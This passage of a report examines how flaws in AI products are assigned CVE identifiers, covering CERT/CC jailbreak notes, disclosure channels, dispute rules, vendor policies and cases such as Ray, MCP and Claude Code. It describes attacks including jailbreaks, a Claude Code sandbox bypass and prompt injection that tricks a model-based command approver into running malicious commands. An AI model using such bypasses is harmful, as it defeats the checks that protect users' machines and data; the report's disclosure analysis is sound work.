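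DeepSeek was the only company with a statement in the note. Its staff concluded that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example were hallucinations, so no information had leaked. It considered the matter "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The note records DeepSeek as not affected by Inception, although it is also on the list of affected services. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X, although it also wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services.

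CERT/CC did not explain the missing IDs in either note. As a CNA, it could at least have considered assigning them, so publishing without them may reflect its analysts' old preference for treating such flaws as weaknesses. In December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative, a bug-bounty programme, also published an advisory without a CVE ID, *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023). It covers a way to make ChatGPT describe people in pictures against its policy, and gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5.

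### Where excluded flaws can go

Finders have several other places to report a model's behaviour, but most of them were built for different purposes.

| Channel | What it records | Who may submit | Who must respond | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A weakness in an AI system, or a report of a concrete case | Any contributor | Nobody | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports |
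| AI Incident Database (AIID) | An event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did | Anyone, even anonymously | Nobody | 1,366 incidents, from 5,499 reports, by March 2026 |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | A breach of what a model's documentation promises | Any user | The maker, then a panel on appeal | A trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024 |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident | Anyone, even anonymously | Nobody | Tests of early prototypes |

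The counts come from Krawczyk and colleagues. AVID's ten reports include two from 2025, so the project is still active, but few people use it. Its entry *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023) describes the email-filter flaw and identifies it by its CVE ID. AIID is much busier because it collects events such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, many of which reach the news. Its standard fields cover the system, the organisation using it and the people harmed, but not the affected version or a fix. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody is also a poor fit.

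Cattell and Ghosh proposed a procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure. A maker would publish a document stating what its whole system is meant to do and which known problems it does not intend to fix. A user who found the system violating this document would submit sample inputs and the resulting outputs. The maker would decide whether the samples showed a violation, and a user who disagreed could appeal to independent adjudicators. The adjudicators could examine the maker's confidential data, for instance to see whether the user had picked unrepresentative samples. Software would periodically retest accepted flaws in case they returned in a later model.

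This approach directly addresses whose policy counts, but it favours makers who promise little. Cattell and Ghosh acknowledge that Mistral's documentation for a base model was too sparse for the process to work. Hackers tested the idea in August 2024 on OLMo, an openly released language model. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the organisers opened by declaring that the audience would fail to find flaws in OLMo, and the exercise ran into technical, legal and ethical difficulties.

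In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a reporting form of the same name, which they developed after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and the number of fields across the 12 ranged from 7 to 53. FLARE-AI has six compulsory questions and can send one report to several developers, databases and coordinators, including CERT/CC. Sending a single report this way would have suited Kuszmar, whose second note concerned eight services. FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw resembles the CVE definition of a vulnerability but covers safety policies as well as security policies, so it includes jailbreaks.

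Sending the report is optional, and recipients have no duty to act on it. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so it provides no public list that two people could use to check whether they have found the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

A CVE ID connects a flaw to scanners, the NVD's product lists and CISA's deadlines, but it does not oblige the maker to repair the flaw. These connections would achieve little for a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, which people can already refer to by CERT/CC's own number. They would matter far more for a backdoored model that thousands of companies had downloaded, because someone would have to find every copy. A maker that objects to a CVE record can have it tagged as Disputed, whereas Cattell and Ghosh found that AVID and AIID gave makers no way to contest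 an entry.

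## Who decides: the supplier's first say and the right to dispute

A researcher who wants a CVE ID for a flaw in an AI product usually has to ask the product's maker first, because of the right of first refusal. The researcher can challenge a refusal, but the procedure depends on whether the flaw is already public.

### From report to ruling

For publicly disclosed flaws, the CVE Program's current rules set out four steps:

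1. The person who wants an ID contacts the CNA with the most fitting scope.
2. The CNA has 72 hours to respond. The case moves on if it declines, doesn't reply, or has already announced that it will not assign.
3. A Root decides whether there is a vulnerability.
4. If the Root finds one, it must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an ID, no later than 72 hours after the Root learned of the refusal.

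A supplier can therefore delay an ID for a public flaw but can't veto it. It has more control over an undisclosed flaw. If its CNA decides that the flaw isn't a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. If the CNA agrees that it is one but chooses not to assign an ID, the August 2026 revision doesn't require a dispute. A finder that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope may then assign the ID or ask a CNA of last resort to do it. This gives a reluctant supplier a reason to deny the vulnerability, because admitting it makes it easier for someone else to publish a record.

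A finder could use the faster path by publishing the flaw, but that would expose users who have no fix yet and may break the supplier's terms for accepting reports. The August revision partly addresses this problem by requiring each CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning it or publishing a record. A CNA that doesn't do so effectively gives up its right of first refusal.

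It is unclear when the 72-hour limit starts. In January 2026 the Board discussed a dispute in which a supplier's CNA had not regarded a reported flaw as a vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the 72 hours are meant to start only after somebody has determined that there is a vulnerability. That is hard to reconcile with the rule for public flaws, under which a case can go to a Root after 72 hours without a response, even if nobody has yet determined whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Board's reading holds, a supplier can keep a case open for as long as it is investigating. The August revision lists no change to this rule.

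The supplier did not win that dispute. A second CNA took the case to MITRE's Top-Level Root on a researcher's behalf and eventually published a record itself.

By contrast, the supplier won a dispute over curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describes it in *a CVE dispute* (2026). Under unusual conditions, curl could accept a website's security certificate for a name that the certificate did not cover. The project fixed the bug in December 2025 but decided that the risk was too small for a CVE ID. The person who had reported the bug escalated the case to MITRE. The dispute reached the project on 10 February 2026, and MITRE asked for its reasons again on 28 May and 15 June. Stenberg sent much the same answer each time. On 24 June, 134 days after the dispute began, the Top-Level Root agreed with curl and said that this ruling was final.

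The result seems reasonable, but the ruling offers little guidance for the next case. It repeats curl's point that an attacker would already need local access and privileges, and says the Root agrees. Stenberg's post relies more on the work each new ID creates for security teams around the world, who have to install updates. He estimates that curl's library is installed about thirty billion times. MITRE says disputes over validity are common with CNAs that have a "bug bar", a minimum level of risk for assigning an ID. The CVE definition of a vulnerability contains no such minimum.

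When a finder wins a dispute, MITRE's CNA of last resort treats the case as an ordinary request and ranks it among all its other pending submissions.

### Disputed and rejected records

Suppliers also contest records that others have already published. MITRE says these disputes are more common than disputes before publication. The CVE Program (2022) adopted its first dispute policy in September 2022. Under that policy, a complaint went to the responsible CNA, then to its Root and the Top-Level Root. The final level was the Council of Roots, which could choose whether to hear the complaint.

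Many people compared the dispute process to a "black box", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025). On 2 July 2025, the Board approved a revised policy that clarified the procedure and took effect immediately. VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists this policy as version 2.0. The program also added definitions of "adjudicator", "escalation" and "CVE Record dispute" to its glossary.

A CNA that accepts an objection can correct the record, or reject the record if, for example, the CNA now thinks there is no vulnerability or two IDs cover the same flaw. The CNA must explain its decision. If the disagreement continues, the record can stay in the catalogue with the Disputed tag and an explanation, which CVE Program members must show wherever they display the record. Red Hat, one of the Roots, says it must also document the dispute in the record when it assigns an ID after an appeal.

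Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted how often this happens in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026).

| Year in the CVE ID | All records | Tagged as Disputed at the time of the count | Disputed, then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

In each of these years, people disputed fewer than one record in 200. Most disputed records survived, although only about 56% did in 2024. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, or that the process may be so tiresome that few people use it. His figures can't include a case like curl's, because when a refusal to issue a record stands, there is no record to tag as disputed. The figures measure how often people contest published records, but not how often finders and suppliers disagree. This omission matters for AI products because some suppliers announce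 in advance that they will not consider whole types of flaw.

Some records stay disputed permanently, and in October 2025 the Board discussed what to do about them. According to the CVE Program's minutes, one suggestion was to let a group with several perspectives make the final decisions. Other participants saw more value in the current policy of presenting both views, so that organisations can decide for themselves based on how they use the product. The Board asked a working group to list all the open disputes for review. A later episode of the program's podcast We Speak CVE, *CVE Record Disputes Explained*, covered whether every dispute needs to be resolved.

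A panel would be most useful when the parties disagree about facts, such as whether an attack works on the named version, because few administrators have time to test that themselves. Showing both views makes more sense when the parties agree on what the product does but not on whether it is acceptable. A bank and a hobbyist could reasonably reach different conclusions about an agent that runs commands without asking. The drawback of showing both views is that a company's patching software needs a yes-or-no answer.

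### What AI companies say they will assign

The CVE rules require every CNA to publish guidance on how it assigns IDs. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by CISA, the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, also advises suppliers to define a process for assigning them.

OpenAI, which assigns CVE IDs for its own products as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), published its policy on 20 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix, but not to flaws on its own servers. To get an ID, a flaw must be exploitable and an important security issue. Misconfigurations, informational findings and fixes that only add an extra layer of defence do not qualify. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses are outside the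 policy, and OpenAI asks people to report them through other channels.

Distinguishing distributed software from servers makes sense for patching, because customers can't update OpenAI's servers. But customers may need to know whether a flaw exposed their data, and the CVE rules recommend disclosure and an ID when other people have to assess a risk. Microsoft assigned an ID to EchoLeak, the data leak in its hosted Copilot, even though customers had nothing to install. A similar leak in ChatGPT would generally not get one under OpenAI's policy. The CVE rules also forbid CNAs from basing decisions about IDs solely on the type of technology, and list cloud services as an example. The word "generally" in OpenAI's policy lets it comply by making exceptions.

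OpenAI's policy excludes misconfigurations but does not define the term, which could cause more disagreement. If a coding agent comes with a risky setting turned on, the supplier might call it a misconfiguration, but under the CVE rules, a CNA should often treat an insecure default as a vulnerability.

By 2025, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all addressed AI flaws in their reporting policies, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). Anthropic invited reports about model safety in Claude. Google had a dedicated channel for abuse risks but rejected reports of jailbreaks, partly because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Microsoft published a table for rating the severity of AI flaws. These policies determine which reports a company will review or pay for, but a report can qualify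 for a reward without leading to a CVE ID.

### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao and his co-authors, at the University of Edinburgh, looked for the vulnerability reporting policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They took the companies from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

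The researchers extracted 140 "AI-specific vulnerabilities" from those policies, each a type of flaw that a company names as in or out of scope rather than an individual bug. They sorted these types into three groups.

| Group | What the policies describe | Share of the 140 | In scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | A broken security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 32 (23%) | 29 of 32 (91%) |
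| AI models | An attack on a model, such as prompt injection or data poisoning | 58 (41%) | 40 of 58 (69%) |
| AI features | Unwanted behaviour, such as harmful output or hallucination | 50 (36%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Rates varied widely within the groups behind these averages. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions and model extraction (copying a model by querying it) in 9 of 10, but jailbreaks were in scope in only 3 of 11 and hallucinations in 1 of 7. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies welcome reports of model extraction because it threatens their intellectual property. Companies were much less interested in reports that users could get a chatbot to misbehave in their own sessions.

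Eight vendors excluded certain flaws because they saw no demonstrable impact, and seven because the behaviour was expected. Five cited a lack of reproducibility, and two said the flaw could not be patched. "Expected behaviour" is the most contentious of these reasons because the supplier decides what behaviour is expected.

The study is better evidence of which types of flaw companies accept than of exact acceptance rates. Some counts are so small that two or three policies could change a percentage considerably. Most vendors didn't mention AI flaws, though some of them may accept such reports in practice. The coding seems fairly reliable, as two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed.

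### A fix without an ID

In May 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan complained that Anthropic had fixed a flaw in Claude Code without telling users. Guan had found a way around Claude Code's network sandbox, which is meant to limit the internet addresses the agent can reach. He dated the flaw to 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan objected that the company had neither assigned a CVE ID nor mentioned the flaw in its release notes.

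Anthropic replied that its own security team had found and fixed the flaw first. It said the fix appeared in a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on 31 March, three days before Guan submitted his report.

That is a good reason to mark the report as a duplicate, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't tell users. By these dates, the sandbox had been unreliable for more than five months. A team that had relied on it to protect passwords might have wanted to check its network logs or replace the passwords, but nobody would have known to do that from installing an update. The CVE rules only recommend disclosure in such a case, so Anthropic did not clearly break them. Guan still has the better argument about notice, because users needed to assess the risk regardless of who found the flaw.

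Some of Anthropic's sandbox flaws do appear in the catalogue. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes one from April, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes another from July. One possible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's own staff found the flaw that Guan reported. OpenAI's policy likewise covers only flaws found outside its standard internal security processes. If this is common among suppliers, more flaws may go unrecorded as companies get better at finding their own bugs with AI.

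Guan also complained about an earlier sandbox flaw, which Anthropic fixed in November 2025. That flaw did get an ID, CVE-2025-66479, but the record listed only sandbox-runtime, which Guan described as "a library most Claude Code users do not know exists by name". A single ID was correct under the CVE rules if Claude Code and sandbox-runtime shared the faulty code. However, the record could have listed Claude Code as affected too, so that scanners could alert its users.

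Some users heard about the later flaw from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national CERT. Its warning, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, cites SecurityWeek and advises users to update and to limit the agent's access to sensitive data. Scanners that work from CVE IDs can't use such a notice, although users can. The flaw was public once Guan had published his account, so anyone could request an ID for it, and a Root would have to rule on any refusal.

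### Better knowledge and a conflict of interest

The main argument for giving suppliers the first say is that they know their products. A supplier can read the code, identify the affected versions and notice when two reports describe the same bug. Outsiders may not be able to tell which check is missing, as with REMS and Windsurf. Suppliers' knowledge is also more valuable now that AI tools can produce convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Stenberg says curl became a CNA partly so that there would be "No more bogus CVEs".

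The CVE Program also depends on voluntary contributions, which make up about 90% of the material in its database, according to The Record. Suppliers might contribute less if outsiders could assign IDs to their products without asking them.

Suppliers also have a clear conflict of interest. A CVE ID can embarrass a supplier, create work for its customers and help its competitors win sales. A supplier that refuses an ID avoids all this, while its customers bear most of the risk if the refusal is wrong. Stenberg's argument about the burden of updates is sincere and probably right for curl, but a less careful company could use it to justify almost any refusal.

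Roots should defer to suppliers on how a product works, but much less on what its users expect. OpenAI knows better than any outsider whether a certain request can reach another customer's files. It has no similar advantage in judging whether an ordinary user would be surprised that an agent sends file names to its maker. Its staff may even be worse judges of that, since they work with the product every day.

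Refusals would be easier to check if CNAs published their reasons. At its January 2026 meeting, the Board broadly agreed that clearer documentation of decisions would prevent misunderstandings. The curl project is a good example, because its whole discussion of the disputed report is public. The CVE rules recommend explaining decisions where that is useful, but they don't require a CNA to publish its refusals. A Root must review serious or repeated violations of the rules, and the Board can revoke a CNA's status. But these powers are a weak check on refusals, because most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are only recommendations.

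### AI companies as finders

Large AI companies now also find flaws in other people's software, and the CVE Program's 2026 pilot lets them become CNAs for those flaws. The pilot runs for six months. The program will then review it and may extend, change or end it.

The CVE Program limits when a participating company can assign an ID:

- If the supplier is a CNA, or appears by name on the program's partner list under another CNA, the AI company must not assign one.
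- If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the AI company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
- If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company must tell it that it can choose a CNA to assign the ID. The AI company can assign an ID and publish a record itself after 72 hours if nobody else has done so.

The company must also provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and, where feasible, propose a fix. These requirements would probably have stopped most of the 54 invented flaws that JFrog found, since nobody could have reproduced them.

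The limits also prevent AI companies from deciding whether flaws in their largest rivals' products are vulnerabilities. A competitor that finds a flaw in ChatGPT can't assign it an ID under the pilot, because OpenAI is a CNA. The competitor has to report the flaw to OpenAI and open a dispute if OpenAI decides that it isn't a vulnerability.

Small suppliers have less protection. A start-up that makes an AI tool but has never joined the CVE Program could have three days to respond before a much larger company, possibly a competitor, publishes a record about its product. The pilot requires the larger company to notify the supplier before disclosure and to avoid exposing users needlessly, which should discourage hasty publication. But a project with one or two maintainers could easily miss the deadline.

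Participants may also apply a stricter standard to others than to themselves. Under the pilot, any publicly disclosed flaw that meets the CVE criteria should get an ID "regardless of severity level". OpenAI's policy for its own products covers only important security issues, so a company with a similar policy could record a minor flaw in a start-up's product but not an equally minor one in its own.

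## Features that their makers defend

A maker can contest a CVE Record even if it agrees that its product behaves as described. For example, it may agree that an outsider can run code through the product but argue that the product is meant to run code. Makers of AI development tools can readily argue this, because many of these tools exist to run code that a user or a model has written.

### Ray and the trusted network

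Ray is an open-source framework for running heavy computing work, such as training a model, across a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs, and Ray runs the code in them. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported in an advisory that Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 had no authentication, so anyone who could reach the job interface over a network could run programs on the cluster.

MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) appeared on 28 November. Two days later, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, responded in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that four of the five reported flaws already had fixes and that it was calling them "bugs rather than vulnerabilities". The fifth, the open job interface, remained. The CVE record has the Disputed tag and summarises Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because, according to its documentation, Ray is not for use outside "a strictly controlled network environment".

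This is a coherent security policy. If network access determines who may submit jobs, everyone who can reach Ray already has permission to run code on it, and doing so crosses no security boundary. Its weakness is that Ray offered no second barrier. Administrators who wanted a login had to build one outside the product, and an attacker who compromised one laptop inside the network could take over the cluster.

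Some administrators did not keep Ray in a controlled network. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, attackers had been exploiting the open interface since September 2023, two months before the record appeared. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-8933 · Anyscale · Anyscale Ray* (2023) describes the ShadowRay campaigns, which took over AI computing clusters and built a self-spreading botnet (a network of hijacked machines). The attacks suggest that Anyscale's warning had not reached everyone who needed it, which matters because rule 4.1.3 requires a risky default to be widely known as well as documented. They don't settle whether Ray had a vulnerability, since attackers will use any service that somebody exposes by mistake.

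The record was a poor guide for those administrators. MITRE gave the product and version as "n/a", and CISA later filled in Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. But Bishop Fox noted that version 2.8.1, which fixed two other flaws, still had no authentication. Upgrading from 2.8.0 to 2.8.1 could therefore stop a scanner that used CISA's list from reporting the flaw, while leaving the interface open. CISA also classified the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf, but that describes a different Ray flaw. Bishop Fox had swapped the two flaws' IDs in its original advisory and corrected them on 4 December 2023, so that mistake may explain the wrong class.

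Ray 2.52.0 added an optional login that uses a secret token, and this led to another dispute. Jonathan Leitschuh reported that the login was off unless an administrator turned it on. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and reports that Anyscale plans to turn the login on by default. GitHub issued its own advisory on 27 November 2025, which remains available in OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025). In December the CVE Record was rejected on the basis of Anyscale's security model, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*.

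These outcomes are hard to reconcile. An outsider who reaches Ray can run code whether it has no login or has one that is off by default, yet only the case without a login has a valid record, which is disputed. That older record's product list still stops at 2.8.0, which weakens the argument that it already covers the newer case, although its text now mentions the token. The CVE rules in force that December also recommended treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, and a record could usefully tell administrators about a setting they can switch on.

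Anyscale's advice has since moved closer to its critics'. After a separate flaw that attackers could exploit on developers' own machines, Anyscale's *Ray CVE-2025-62593 KEV what you need to know* recommended turning on the token login in development as well as production, and described isolation and authentication as "complementary controls, not alternatives". But it keeps the original model, in which every host and service inside the boundary is in effect authorised to submit work. The objection to the 2023 record was still in OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a copy last modified on 24 October 2026.

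### Letting a model decide which commands are safe

AI Code is a coding assistant for the VS Code editor with two settings for running commands automatically. The "execute all commands" setting runs everything. Under "execute safe commands", a model classifies each command as safe or potentially destructive, and the assistant runs the safe ones automatically and asks the user about the rest. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30304* (2026) describes how an attacker can wrap a malicious command in a generic template to make the model classify it as safe, so that the assistant runs it without asking.

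The record links to a collection of similar flaws kept by a security group at Fudan University in Shanghai. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-30306* uses the same description for an assistant called SakaDev, as does ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-30308* for HAI Build Code Generator. The AI Code record contains no reply from the maker and no Disputed tag, so the only defence of the setting there is the product's own description of it.

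There is a good argument that relying on the model's judgement is the flaw. The approval step controls what an agent may do on somebody's computer, but the text the model judges may come from an attacker, who can use prompt injection on the check as well as on the agent. Prompt injection doesn't work on ordinary code that permits only a fixed list of commands, though such a list may have gaps.

But this argument would apply to far more than three small products. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability*, an analysis of leaked source code, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code also has an automatic mode in which a classifier approves or refuses the agent's actions. If using a model for approval were always a vulnerability, the only complete fix would be to remove the feature. Rule 4.1.6 also allows for imperfect defences, and a model that catches most dangerous commands is better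 than no check.

Whether the flaw should have an ID depends partly on how the check fails. If a single template works for "any malicious command", as stated in the record, the check comes close to the rule's exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques, but not if a sentence fooled one model once. The record doesn't include a success rate, model or version, so a reader can't tell which of these the Fudan group found. Based on the description alone, an ID is reasonable because the maker told users that the assistant would still ask before running destructive commands, and an attacker could stop it from asking.

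By this reasoning, the more dangerous "execute all commands" setting would probably not qualify for an ID, since anyone who chooses it knows that nothing will be checked. This is awkward, because a maker could avoid an ID by removing the check. The distinction is still fair to users, because anyone who picked the "safe" setting relied on it.

The record is of little use for patching. MITRE listed the vendor, product and version as "n/a". CISA added a weakness class and a score of 9.6 but no product list, so a scanner that matches product names cannot use the record. ReleaseAlert shows a score of 9.8 for the HAI Build record, which has an identical description. CISA found a public working example but listed no exploitation.

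Three IDs may also be too many. AI Code's identifier in Microsoft's extension marketplace contains "claude-dev", the former name of Cline, an open-source coding assistant that other developers have adapted. Under the CVE rules, the three products should share one ID if they all inherited the setting from the same code, but have separate IDs if each maker wrote its own version.

### Model files that run code

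Some model files can run programs when someone opens them. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding each object, and those instructions can call almost any function. Python's documentation warns users to load pickle files only from sources they trust. For years, that warning was the standard answer to reports that a malicious model could take over a computer.

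The defense that loading model files is risky by design became less convincing once makers offered protection. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, had long saved them with pickle. Its developers added an option to load only the weights and simple data, and made this the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. That April, CVE-2025-32434 described a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that allowed code to run even with the option turned on. The developers could hardly call this risk part of the design, because the option was meant to make loading safe.

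Keras, another library for building models, is a similar case. Its Lambda layers let a model's author include a Python function as part of the model, and their purpose was to run that function. Keras 2.13 introduced a safe mode, on by default, that blocks such functions from loading. In April 2024 CERT/CC assigned CVE-2024-3660 to the versions before 2.13, a decision which classified their documented behaviour as a vulnerability. Two records from 2025 cover failures of the safe mode itself. CVE-2025-1550 is for a specially built file that bypassed it, and CVE-2025-9905 is for an older file format on which it had no effect.

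The Keras IDs fit NVIDIA's view that flaws in loading a model belong to the framework, not the model. They also fit rule 4.1.13, under which a change in security expectations can turn old behaviour into a vulnerability. A Lambda layer behaved the same in 2024 as it had years earlier, but by then people routinely downloaded models from strangers and had a safer way to load them. Pickle's status has not changed in this way. Python's developers still document the danger and leave each library to deal with it, so the IDs go to products that load pickle files carelessly.

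### The Model Context Protocol's local commands

MCP, the standard Anthropic created to connect AI applications to tools, works with tools on a remote server or on the user's own machine. To start a local tool, an application passes a command to an MCP library, which runs it. In April 2026 the security company OX Security described this as a critical flaw at the core of the protocol. The company's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that the library runs whatever command it receives. If the command does not start a tool, the library reports an error, but only after the command has run.

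OX Security distinguishes two ways of using the library in its technical account. A developer can write the command into the program, which OX calls the intended behaviour, or the application can pass along a command that a user typed or that arrived in a request, which OX calls bad practice. OX suggested two possible changes to Anthropic. Developers could list the permitted commands, so that users could only choose from that list, or they could set a flag stating that their program allows arbitrary commands and runs in a "dangerous mode".

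According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the behaviour, calling it "expected" and leaving it to developers to check their input. bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that LangChain and Microsoft also said the behaviour was by design. Their main argument is that a universal standard should not restrict what developers build with it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* found only one apparent change by Anthropic, a recommendation in its security guidance to use MCP adapters "with caution".

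A published copy of Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious local tool "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the local connection "is not a sandbox". This argument is convincing when a user chose to install a tool that turned out to be hostile, but less so for the attacks OX describes, in which a stranger gets a command into a legitimate application's settings and no user chose to run it.

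OX lists no CVE ID for MCP itself, only for applications that pass outside input to the library. These include LiteLLM and DocsGPT, which have patches, and Windsurf, which OX lists only as "Reported". The CVE rule on shared functionality would produce this result, because OX's own example of intended behaviour is a secure way to use the library. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests, which suggests that developers can add effective checks.

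OX partly answers this with the example of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its makers knew about the risk and permitted only certain commands, but OX still got past their restrictions. Accepting commands from users safely is evidently harder than it looks. This is a good reason for Anthropic to add the flag OX asked for, since developers would at least see the danger, but a weaker reason for a single ID. OX claims that a change to the protocol's libraries would instantly protect every project built on them, but an application would be as exposed as before if its developer set the flag.

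The scale is also uncertain. OX cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count includes every program in which the developer wrote a fixed command, so it is a poor measure of how many people are at risk. OX's evidence that the attacks work comes from its own tests, in which it ran commands on six live platforms.

### Claude Code in automated jobs

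Phoenix Security's analysis of the leaked Claude Code source led to another dispute over commands that a product is meant to run. Claude Code's settings can name a command that it runs to fetch login details when needed. A project can come with its own settings, so Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts the project before running the command. In its non-interactive mode, which companies use for automated jobs, it doesn't ask. An attacker could propose a change to a project's settings file, and the job that tests proposed changes would run the attacker's command with access to the company's keys.

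According to Phoenix, Anthropic closed the report on 3 April 2026, saying the behaviour was "working as designed" because whoever starts an automated job takes responsibility for the environment it runs in. An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *How we approach security* already included a note that trust verification is disabled in non-interactive mode. An engineer reading that note would still have to realise that a settings file from a stranger could contain a command.

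Phoenix agrees that running the helper is intentional and calls it "a design decision with security consequences". It objects that companies can't meet the responsibility Anthropic gives them, because Claude Code has no option to ignore helpers or to accept only approved settings. Anthropic compared the helper to a similar one in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Phoenix replied that Git's helper had led to at least seven CVEs since 2020. That history partly supports each side, because Git's developers kept the feature, as Anthropic wants to do, but also blocked particular ways for untrusted text to reach it.

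VulnCheck published the record on 6 April, and OSV's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via Authentication Helper* (2026) marks it as disputed. The record's CVSS values match those for Ray's rejected ID, including the value for an attack that needs no special conditions. That value overstates the danger, because the attacker needs a company that runs Claude Code automatically on projects outsiders can change, though the danger to such a company is serious.

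In a related record, VulnCheck's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code opens a text editor, through which a specially named file could run commands. The record is tagged Disputed but gives no reason. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* also has the tag without a reason, and it has no score from the NVD's own analysts. Without an explanation, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic considers the attack impossible, harmless or intended. It would be very hard to argue that this behaviour is intended, because nobody expects a file's name to be a command.

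Anthropic has responded differently when a user was present to give consent. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* examined commands that came with a project and ran when someone opened it in Claude Code. Anthropic improved the consent dialog after Check Point's first report. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before trusting the project in these cases, whereas an automated job has no user to ask, so Anthropic can argue that it broke no promise there.

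### Five tests and where they conflict

Most of the arguments in these cases come down to five questions.

| Feature | Documented? | On by default? | Would users expect it? | Can an outsider gain access? | Can one product change it? | State of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray's open job interface | Yes | Yes | Experienced administrators would | Yes, if they can reach the network | Yes, with a login | Disputed; a later ID for the default setting was rejected |
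| AI Code's "safe" setting | Yes, but with a promise to ask about destructive commands | Not stated in the record | No | Yes, through injected text | Yes | Published, with no dispute |
| Code in model files | Yes | Once, but PyTorch and Keras now block much of it | Often not | Yes, if someone loads their file | Yes, in each library that loads files | IDs for older Keras versions and for protections that failed |
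| MCP's local commands | Yes | Yes | Developers would, but their users might not | Only if an application passes on outside input | Yes, in each application | No ID for MCP in OX's list; separate IDs for applications |
| Claude Code's helper in automated jobs | Yes | The trust question is off in this mode | The parties disagree | Yes, if they can change the settings | Yes | Disputed |

Documentation and access conflict most often. An outsider can end up running code in every row, so a CNA that considered only access would call all five features vulnerabilities. If it considered only documentation, it might clear all of them except AI Code. Rule 4.1.3 is meant to combine the two, but it doesn't specify who has to know about a documented default.

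That omission matters most for MCP. A Ray administrator can read the warning and act on it, and suffers the consequences of ignoring it. With MCP, a developer reads the documentation, but much of the risk falls on people who use the developer's application and may never have heard of the protocol. Documentation should therefore count heavily in the maker's favour for Ray and much less for an application built on MCP. Claude Code's helper is an intermediate case, because the engineers who set up an automated job can read the manual, but the keys it exposes may belong to other teams.

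The tests for defaults and expectations can also penalise makers for improving their products. PyTorch and Keras received new CVE IDs when their protections failed, and Ray drew a complaint because its optional login was off. A maker that offers no protection can keep citing its warning. Users are still better off with the protections, but a buyer who compares products by counting their CVEs could easily conclude the opposite.

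Whether one product can change the behaviour mainly affects how many IDs to assign. OX and Anthropic disagree about where the fix for MCP belongs, but either way an administrator who runs LiteLLM needs to know which version to install. Hidden data collection would reverse the usual answers, because no outsider has to gain access and the main complaint is the missing documentation.

Even full agreement on the five answers would not guarantee the same result. The answers are almost identical for Ray without a login and Ray with its login turned off, yet only the older record is still valid.

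## China's vulnerability databases and reporting law

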